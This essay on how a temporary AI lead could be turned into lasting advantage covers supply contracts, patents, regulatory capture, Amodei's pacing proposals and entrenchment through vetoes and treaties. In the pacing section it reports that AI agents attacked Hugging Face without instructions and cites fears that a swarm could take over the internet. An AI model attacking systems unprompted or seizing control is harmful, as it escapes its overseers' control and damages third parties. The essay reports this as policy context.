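A binding contract to buy memory at 2025 prices would have been valuable. One research firm expects the average price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to rise 121 percent in 2027. A buyer with prices fixed at 2026 levels would then save up to $1.21 billion on every $1 billion of HBM bought, though part of the rise comes from customers buying more expensive types. Memory accounts for roughly a third of data-centre spending, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Altman meets Samsung executives as chip crunch deepens*, so a developer with a contract at 2025 prices could also have undercut its competitors.

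Memory makers now set the terms of sale. TechRadar reports that Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity to five-year agreements, with minimum prices on its main products and large advance payments. Samsung and SK hynix together earn about 64 percent of the world's DRAM revenue, and neither needed a lead in AI to profit from the shortage.

### Sites, electricity and processors

OpenAI also knew early that AI would need a great deal of electricity. In 2025 its employees travelled the United States looking for sites that could each support a campus of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which relays a report by The Information, OpenAI then found it would have to pay much more to borrow than established companies did. Lenders offered better terms if Oracle signed the lease. Like the first group in the table, OpenAI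 had the knowledge but little capital to act on it.

OpenAI agreed to let SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, build and run a one-gigawatt data centre in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI had hoped it would be the first data centre it built for itself. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, and OpenAI kept control of the design. If OpenAI's models fall behind, it will still have its shares in SB Energy and whatever rights its contract gives it, but SoftBank's side will own the buildings.

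A grid connection can be scarcer than land, but reserving one can commit a developer to years of payments. Under rules that Ohio's regulator approved in July 2025, new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This makes it expensive to reserve power just to keep it from a rival, and a developer would still have to pay if it lost its lead and half its customers.

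Owning processors gives a company little lasting power because better ones soon replace them. About three-quarters of the $45.2 billion that Microsoft spent on equipment and buildings in one recent quarter went on short-lived assets such as processors. OpenAI has designed its own processor, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom. The design took nine months, according to *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026), and OpenAI plans to install the first chips by the end of 2026. A good design may save money for a few years, but OpenAI still needs other companies to make the chip and supply its memory.

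### Buying companies

An insider group could get around these shortages by buying a company that already has land, patents, long-term contracts or a grid connection. It might use its AI to find companies whose owners don't realize how valuable their assets are, such as a drug maker with an abandoned compound that would work against another disease.

Buying scarce assets quietly on a large scale would be hard. In the United States, an investor who passes 5 percent of a listed company's shares and wants to influence the company must disclose this publicly within five business days. The buyer in a large takeover must notify the competition authorities and usually wait at least 30 days. Most owners also demand more than the current share price. A buyer with a four-month lead could complete some purchases in that time, but other investors would see what it was buying and ask why.

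### Patents on what the AI invents

A patent lasts 20 years from the filing date, far longer than any recent lead in AI. The patent office may take more than two years to grant it, but the filing date determines who was first. In the United States, a large company pays $2,000 in basic fees per application, so 10,000 applications would cost about $20 million before lawyers' fees, an amount a leading developer could easily afford.

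The law on inventors is a bigger obstacle. American, British and European law all require an inventor to be human. The US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025 and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. Someone who uses AI can get a patent only if they conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Someone who asks an AI for a better battery and recognises a good answer has probably not done that.

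Patent examiners normally accept the inventors named in an application, so a group could file thousands of applications in its members' names and collect many patents. Enforcing them would be harder, because the other side could demand records of what the person and the AI had each contributed. Even unenforced, the patents might deter companies that couldn't afford a lawsuit. An application must also explain how to make and use the invention, so the group couldn't claim a whole field by listing every AI-generated idea that might work.

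### Research that nobody else has seen

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. One result describes where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers, cannot be zero.

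OpenAI gave these results away, and would have had trouble owning them, since nobody can patent a theorem. But the release gives some idea of how much research a developer could accumulate before outsiders had access to the same system. If a company held 722 unpublished results in chemistry or medicine, its insiders would know which factories, raw materials and smaller companies were about to become valuable.

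The group would have to decide what to do with each result. Keeping it secret costs little, but the secret loses most of its value when a competitor's AI finds the same thing. A patent application protects the result after competitors catch up, but the application normally becomes public after 18 months. Publishing right away gives the group no ownership of the result, though it generally stops anyone else from patenting the same invention later. Under Hirshleifer's theory, the group should publish if it has already bought the assets that the result makes valuable.

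Some of this research would lose value faster than the rest. A group that found a cheaper way to make steel might have to build or buy a steelworks to benefit, and competitors could catch up before it finished. Buying a particular ore deposit could take only a few weeks.

### Claims on space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and nobody owns the rest. Davidson, writing for Forethought, also asks whether a country could use a temporary lead to take most of it.

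He distinguishes creating dominance from preserving it. Suppose a country with 60 percent of the world's economy can build 60 percent of the solar collectors in space. It gets much richer, but so do the others, and its share is still 60 percent. Suppose another country has 90 percent of the world's economy because its technology is temporarily far ahead. Without space, its technology would eventually stop improving and others would catch up. If it takes 90 percent of the solar system's resources before then, it keeps that share even after others have matched its technology.

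To create dominance, a leader would have to take a larger share of space than it has of the economy. Davidson leaves open whether it could. That depends partly on how fast the equipment can copy itself. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of equipment and double it at the same rate until no room is left. If equipment doubles every year, a four-month head start gives the leader about 56 percent of the total. If it doubles every month, the same head start gives the leader 94 percent, or 16 times as much as its rival. Nobody can build anything close to such equipment today, and a rival that saw the leader's expansion coming might use force to stop it.

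The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate space, the moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or in any other way. A company can't avoid this ban by acting alone, because the treaty makes each government responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them.

The treaty is less clear about extracted materials. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own and sell what they mine from an asteroid, though not the asteroid itself, and a few other countries have similar laws. Under the treaty, equipment in space also still belongs to its owner. A company could therefore own a million solar collectors without owning the space around them, but if they left no room for anyone else, the effect might be much the same as owning that space. A country can also withdraw from the treaty on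 a year's notice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work on rules for property in space now, before anyone has a large advantage to protect.

### How governments can take the gain back

Governments can tax land on earth. When oil and gas prices rose sharply in 2022, Britain introduced a windfall tax within months and later raised the total rate on North Sea profits from 65 to 78 percent. A group that had bought North Sea fields before prices rose would then have kept less than a quarter of any further profit. It could have avoided the tax on future profits by selling before the government acted, but then it would have had money instead of the asset.

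Governments can also take property outright. The US Constitution requires fair compensation, usually the market price, so an owner who bought before a price rise would keep much of the financial gain but lose whatever power came from controlling the asset. If a country's electricity depended on a few sites that one company had quietly bought, the government would have good reason to take the sites and pay for them.

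### What the insiders can own themselves

The company would normally own these assets, and the insiders would benefit only through their shares. While the company is private, they can usually sell their shares only with its permission.

Insiders could try to buy the assets for themselves instead. In 1931 Charles Guth, the president of a chain of sweet shops called Loft, personally acquired control of Pepsi-Cola and used Loft's money and employees to build it up. Loft sued, and in 1939 the Supreme Court of Delaware confirmed that Guth's Pepsi shares belonged to Loft, because he had taken an opportunity he should have offered to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so an executive who used an unreleased model to find undervalued land and bought it personally could lose the land to the company in the same way.

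However, somebody would have to find out and sue. Delaware law also lets a company give up its claim to business opportunities in advance, so a group that controlled the board might have the company do that.

An executive can also gain openly by owning part of a business that their company might buy from. Altman chaired Oklo, which develops nuclear reactors, until April 2025, when he stepped down to avoid a conflict of interest as Oklo looked for deals with AI companies, possibly including OpenAI.

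Insider-trading law makes trading shares riskier for insiders than buying land. In the United States, it is illegal to trade securities using important private information if doing so breaches a duty to the source of that information. The ban can cover shares in companies other than the insider's own. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, liable for buying options on a similar company's shares after he learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. An AI company employee who knows that an unreleased model will hurt a software company's sales could likewise break the law by betting against the software company's shares.

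In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as the date of a product launch. Knowing a launch date early is foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense, because everyone eventually learns the date. Few people bet large sums on such questions, so an insider who tried to win millions would quickly move the odds and attract attention.

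## Regulation that protects whoever is already ahead

Governments can take away what a leader has bought, but they can also shield that leader from competitors. In *regulatory capture*, public rules or regulators come to serve the firms they govern. A captured rule is useful to a company that expects rivals to catch up, because the government keeps enforcing the rule even after the company's products are no longer better than its rivals'.

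George Stigler gave the standard explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 a year each and brings five companies $20 million each. Hardly any customer will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company will spend a few million on lobbyists and campaign donations. Stigler thought an industry with political power would often prefer limits on new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new companies that would take a share of it.

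The most direct route to regulatory capture is an entry licence, which newcomers need and established firms already have. A rule can also impose a fixed cost that only large firms can easily afford, or exempt firms already in the market. The European Union, for example, gave providers of general-purpose AI models on the market before August 2025 two extra years to bring those models into line with its new rules.

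Regulators can also come to favor the leading companies without anyone taking a bribe. Regulators who lack expertise have to rely on what the industry tells them, and an agency assessing whether an unreleased model is dangerous can get most of the information only from its developer. Staff also move between companies and regulators, and may come to see problems as the industry does.

### One cost, four sizes of company

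Suppose a new rule costs every AI company, whatever its size, $10 million a year in audits, lawyers and paperwork. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Rule covers everyone | Rule covers only revenue above $500m |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | 20% | 0 |
| $490m | 2% | 0 |
| $510m | 2% | 2% |
| $20bn | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without a threshold, the smallest company loses a fifth of its revenue and may have to close, while the largest is hardly affected. The largest may even want the rule. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue and picks up $100 million of business from companies that close, it gains $20 million in profit, which is more than the $10 million the rule costs it.

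If a regulation applies only above a revenue threshold, large companies pay to comply and small ones don't. Companies just above the threshold are worst off. At a 20% profit margin, a company just below a $500 million threshold makes about $100 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it needs revenue of $550 million to make that much after compliance costs, so it might stop growing or sell itself to a larger company.

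### The airlines and their board

In 1938 Congress created the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Airlines that had flown a route from mid-May to late August of that year got a permanent licence for it almost automatically. Sixteen large "trunk" airlines started this way, and the Board never let another company join them. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications and granted none, though it licensed smaller airlines for local routes.

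The Board had no authority over flights within a single state, so travellers could compare fares with and without its control. In the mid-1970s, an airline that flew only in California charged about $19 for the 338 miles from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Airlines under the Board charged about $39 to fly almost the same distance from Chicago to Minneapolis.

Despite high fares, the airlines mostly earned less than the 12 percent return the Board considered reasonable. They couldn't compete on price, so they competed by flying more often, with planes only about half full. The Board protected them from newcomers but not from each other. An AI company would have the same problem with any rule that protects several leading developers at once.

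Senator Edward Kennedy used the Californian fares as evidence in hearings in 1975. Two years later President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to chair the Board, and Kahn began approving discounts and new routes before Congress changed the law. Congress deregulated the airlines in October 1978, although most of the large ones opposed it, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. Braniff went bankrupt in 1982, and Pan Am and Eastern stopped flying in 1991.

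Congress can repeal captured rules, but these gave airlines forty years of benefit from three months of flying in 1938. The airlines kept part of that benefit after the Board was gone. The government had limited take-offs and landings at the most crowded airports since 1969, and in 1985 it let airlines keep the slots they were using and sell them. A new airline still needed a slot to fly to Washington's National Airport, even though it no longer needed the Board's permission.

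### Whom the AI laws cover

The main laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union mostly require developers to write documentation, test their models and report accidents. None of them requires a licence to train a model. The laws all use thresholds, usually based on the number of computing operations used in training.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500m | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
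| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and its training data; above the line, also assess risks, report incidents and secure the model |

The difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations matters a lot to a small company. Suppose a processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ operations then costs about $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million. The $10 million rule adds 72 percent to the cost of the smaller run and 7 percent to the larger. If computing gets 30 percent cheaper every year, the smaller run will cost only about $3.3 million after four years, but the rule will still cost $10 million.

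Legislators can therefore set the threshold too low or too high, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out. A revenue threshold is safer for startups, because improvements in chips don't bring more of them under the rules.

The choice of threshold became a public dispute in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, objected that the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A hostile column on the website Hot Air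 puts today's largest training runs at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the draft's threshold.

Safety advocates had the opposite complaint. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would first have had to persuade a federal court. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, who would not have needed a licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

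The two complaints are compatible, because a rule that covers many companies but rarely stops anyone would cost startups money and leave the leaders free to do nearly everything they already do. The draft would also have preempted, or overridden, some state laws. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the preemption wording.

### What AI companies want from regulators

Weak rules can be a form of capture too. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. These opinions come from a small group and predate most current laws, so they show which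 routes informed people expected companies to use, but not how often those routes work.

Abiri likewise argues that deregulation persists partly because it serves companies that want to avoid oversight. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules shows how that interest might shape a draft law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption of state law in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurements or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress passed such a law quickly, states would lose their regulatory powers before the federal system could do much.

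AI developers' lobbying has grown from a low base. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million, compared with about $26 million for Meta. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who prefer light national rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger ones.

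Stigler's argument works best when voters aren't paying attention, and American voters have started paying attention to AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, more than half of respondents said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.

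### The proposal to pace the frontier

The most disputed proposals for regulation in 2026 came from Amodei. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which he and others call recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

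He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democracies agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

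Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI soon promised the same.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. Regulators would also hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a much more capable model could be used only for safety work on future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. It adds that the law would cover only frontier companies, leave them liable for harm, and let states impose stricter rules.

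Anthropic has tried some of this itself. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company now waits 14 days before letting a new model work on the next one, and that it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also writes that embedded evaluators have begun work there. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the plan but thinks the companies are giving evaluators less access than an employee would have, because they still have trade secrets to protect.

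The White House has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Neither step gives a company legal protection from competitors.

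Congress may go further. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she introduced with a Republican in July. The new version would override only weaker state laws, and would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models.

### The charge that this would be a cartel

Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, mostly to avoid falling behind the other. If both agree to cut this to $6 billion, neither gains on the other and each saves $4 billion. They would benefit from the agreement even if it did nothing for safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that these savings are the attraction, since the leading developers lose money and could spend less if they didn't have to fear more aggressive competitors.

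The article also compares embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that American railways once lobbied for. Railways that had secretly agreed to keep prices high could use the rates to check whether any of them were cheating. The comparison is fair, because whatever lets companies verify a safety agreement would also help them enforce a cartel. Verification alone therefore can't show whether they have made a safety agreement or formed a cartel.

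American antitrust law prohibits many agreements between competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a promise to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Amodei therefore wants the government to waive the law for certain safety discussions. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the waiver would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of their work. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse.

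Other current and former antitrust officials say that companies need no exemption to work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes several of them, but it also points out that the government's model for such cooperation, a 2014 policy on sharing technical warnings about cyberattacks, doesn't settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop a product or when to release it. Amodei needs that kind of agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looked for ways to permit joint safety work while keeping the core of competition law. A statute that sets the pace for everyone would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

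Sacks's simpler answer is that the leading companies should just slow down. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow down. He also says that METR isn't independent because it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Karpf has a different worry about the evaluators in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

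An insider group would also have reason to seek influence over an agency that can block any frontier model. The group could use the agency against a competitor for as long as its influence lasted, whether or not it had a lead. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who could switch it off.

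### What the proposals would do to a leader

Amodei answers the charge of harming small companies by saying that the rules Anthropic supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. This was a weak answer for the October draft if the 10²⁵ line was the draft's only test of size. It is a better answer for a law with a high revenue threshold, because a startup would have no compliance costs until it was quite large. But the startup might still need permission once it became a serious competitor.

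Another column in Townhall, by Erick Erickson, argues that Amodei's September essay asked for audits, which large companies can easily afford, and left out liability, which grows with the harm a product does. (Erickson says that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the column.) In November Amodei said that following the rules should not protect a company from being sued, so his plan no longer leaves out liability.

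A speed limit could even hurt the leader most. Suppose a leader is four months ahead, each generation of models takes six months to build with the help of the last one, and the law requires a three-month wait before a new model can be used. If the rule applies to both companies' models, each generation takes nine months and the leader stays four months ahead. But if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, the follower can use its equivalent model immediately. The leader's advantage then falls to one month in the next generation, and the follower is ahead in the one after that.

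The leader would therefore want the law to treat a follower's model as new even when the leader already has an equally good one. Few legislators would notice that this determines whether the leader keeps its lead, because it sounds like a technicality.

If the leading company slows down alone, it also gives up much of its advantage. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a four-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about a third of it. This somewhat supports his claim that the rules have to bind everyone, although a company that wanted a cartel would make the same claim.

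O'Callahan (2026), who signed a petition for pacing in July, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believes the signatories he knows are sincere. They may well be, but their sincerity doesn't determine what a rule would do. A company can believe in a rule and profit from it, and the rule can still be worth having. Drug trials are expensive, which favours large drug companies, yet few people want to go back to selling untested drugs. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* imagines drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug can reach the market. That process would mainly protect the companies, whereas real trials protect patients in a way that cheaper rules couldn't.

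One test of any AI rule is whether a cheaper version would protect the public as well. Requiring a company to report that its AI agents attacked somebody costs little and would be hard to replace. Requiring every developer to hire one of two approved auditors would need a much stronger justification. Some critics think the leading companies would give up too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI altogether, so Anthropic would have no lead in that technology to protect.

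### Rules that slow foreign rivals

Since 2022, American export controls have restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that stricter rules could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That is roughly two to three and a half times the seven-month average Epoch AI found. The paper relies on an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. More computing power lets a developer run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as AI does more of the research.

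According to the paper, Chinese developers have stayed close in two ways. They get American chips by smuggling them or by renting them in other countries, which the rules then in force did not prevent. They also copy American models through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers. It wants Congress to state clearly that this is illegal and American companies to share information about it.

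Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting distillation, which copies its products. A broad ban could also protect it from American startups, which might use a leader's answers to train cheaper competitors. Because distillation is one of the main ways capabilities spread, the wording of a ban could matter more to a company that is behind than the cost of an audit.

In the paper, as in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a longer lead also attracts allies. If China couldn't match American AI until 2029 or 2030, the United States and its partners would have time to write international rules, and more countries would buy American systems. Those countries would already be using American infrastructure if China later caught up. But the paper presents this as one of two scenarios and doesn't estimate how likely it is, or how many of those countries would keep using American systems once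 they had a choice.

Export controls have been hard to keep in place, partly because other American companies want to sell to China. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips abroad, and Congress is considering several stricter measures for the annual defence bill. One would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China, though a later Congress could repeal it.

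These controls don't help Anthropic stay ahead of OpenAI or Google, which can buy the same chips. But combined with domestic rules that keep out newcomers, they could leave a few American companies with little competition except from each other. Those companies would then be much like the airlines, which spent most of the profit on competing.

### How long it takes to get a rule

A four-month lead would normally be over long before a new law applied, although legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, about nine months after its introduction, and it took effect three months later. New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and it applies from January 2027. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than four years before its duties for general-purpose models began.

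An insider group with better AI could quickly draft a bill or a technical standard and calculate which competitors a given threshold would restrict. If the company's staff were the only people who understood the newest systems, officials would probably have to ask them for advice. But the group would still need votes, and the resulting rule would protect every company it did not restrict, including the group's closest rivals.

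However, the company doesn't have to stay ahead until the law passes. The airlines of 1938 only had to be flying on the dates that Congress chose. The most valuable part of an AI law for an insider group might be a similar date, or a threshold that the group's next competitor is about to cross. Either can fit in a single line of a long bill.

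## Offices, votes and vetoes that are hard to take back

Congress ended the airlines' protection with an ordinary vote, and the airlines had no votes to stop it. Companies can drop a voluntary promise such as the White House Accord even more easily. *Entrenchment* means arranging rules so that a position takes more support to undo than it took to create. A position is safest when its holder can block its removal.

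The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives its members votes roughly in proportion to what they contribute. Most decisions need a simple majority, but changing the contributions or amending the founding treaty takes 85 percent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 percent, so a change that every other member supports gets about 83.5 percent and fails. In general, when a change needs a share *T* of the votes, anyone with more than 1 − *T* can block it.

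If other members gained votes equal to a tenth of today's total, the American share would fall to 15 percent and the veto would disappear. But votes depend on members' contributions, and changing those takes 85 percent of the vote, so the United States can block the change that would end its veto. Amending the treaty used to take 80 percent. In the 1970s the American share was heading below 20 percent, and members raised the threshold to 85 percent in amendments that took effect in 1978.

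The United States can use its IMF veto by doing nothing. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double their contributions and shift votes towards China and other fast-growing economies. Congress didn't approve the change until December 2015, so it took effect only in January 2016. The United States can't pass measures alone with 16.5 percent of the votes, but a country that expects others to catch up may care more about keeping the power it has.

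### Why leaders write rules and others accept them

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry studied what the winners of major wars did with their power. A country that has just won is usually stronger than it expects to remain. It can take as much as possible right away, or it can set up institutions that preserve some of its advantages after it declines. Weaker countries accept these institutions because the rules also restrain the winner and give them a say. In effect, they get better terms early on in exchange for some of what they could have demanded later.

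The table gives an invented example. Without rules, the two sides waste some of the 100 units available in each period on fighting over them.

| | While the leader is ahead | After catch-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, no rules | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Others, no rules | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Leader, with rules | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Others, with rules | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Both sides do better with rules. The leader has no reason to break them early, since it would gain 10 and then lose 20. But once the others have caught up, they could get 50 instead of 40 by abandoning the rules. The rules therefore last only if abandoning them also brings the others a loss of more than 10.

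Ikenberry thinks institutions become hard to abandon because governments and companies build so much around them. Randall Schweller, another political scientist, objected in a 2001 review that fear of the Soviet Union did more than any rule to hold the Western order together after 1945. The order's survival after the Soviet collapse supports Ikenberry's view, but the United States was then stronger than ever, so the order still hadn't faced a rival catching up with it.

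In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish legal power, such as the right to vote or to appoint judges, from de facto power, which comes from having weapons, money or a crowd. De facto power can be brief. A crowd that could overthrow the government this year may be unable to gather next year, so it has little reason to believe a promise of better treatment later. It demands the vote instead, which it will still have after it disperses. A lead in AI is also a kind of de facto power, and its holder could convert it into a seat or a veto in the same way.

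Acemoglu and Robinson also describe the reverse in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008). After the American Civil War, constitutional amendments freed the slaves and gave black men the vote. Southern landowners lost legal power, but they kept most of the land and used violence and local politics to regain control. By the early 1900s few black men in the South could vote, although the constitution still gave them the right to.

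### Vetoes, bombs and battleships

The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States) obtained their vetoes in 1945, as they were winning the Second World War. At the founding conference in San Francisco, Australia led the smaller countries in trying to limit the veto. They gave in after the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of them and said they would be doing the same if they defeated the veto.

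Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each of the five can therefore block an amendment that would remove its veto. Members have changed the size of the Council only once, when they added four temporary seats in 1965. Britain and France have lost their empires since 1945 but still have the same veto power as the United States.

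The UN Charter protects a permanent seat on the Security Council better than it protects the government holding it. China's seat originally belonged to Chiang Kai-shek's government, which lost the mainland to the communists in 1949 and withdrew to Taiwan. It kept the seat until 1971, when the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, decided that the government in Beijing represented China. This didn't amend the Charter, so Chiang's government couldn't veto it. An insider group with a seemingly permanent office could lose it in much the same way if someone else can decide who the rightful holder is.

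The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified, China by little more than two years. A country that tests a device later cannot gain the status unless the treaty is amended, and any amendment needs the approval of all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members other than the five recognised nuclear-armed states got help with peaceful nuclear energy, a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build bombs. Nearly every country joined. The treaty was originally meant to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four now have nuclear weapons. The original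 five still have a special legal status under the treaty.

An earlier attempt had failed completely. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work everywhere, from uranium mining onwards. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own project while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Americans would have known how to build more even after giving them up.

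The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no chance in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto it had obtained the year before. In terms of the table above, the Soviet Union expected to catch up soon, so it had a lot to lose from the rules and little to gain from them early on. It exploded its first bomb in August 1949.

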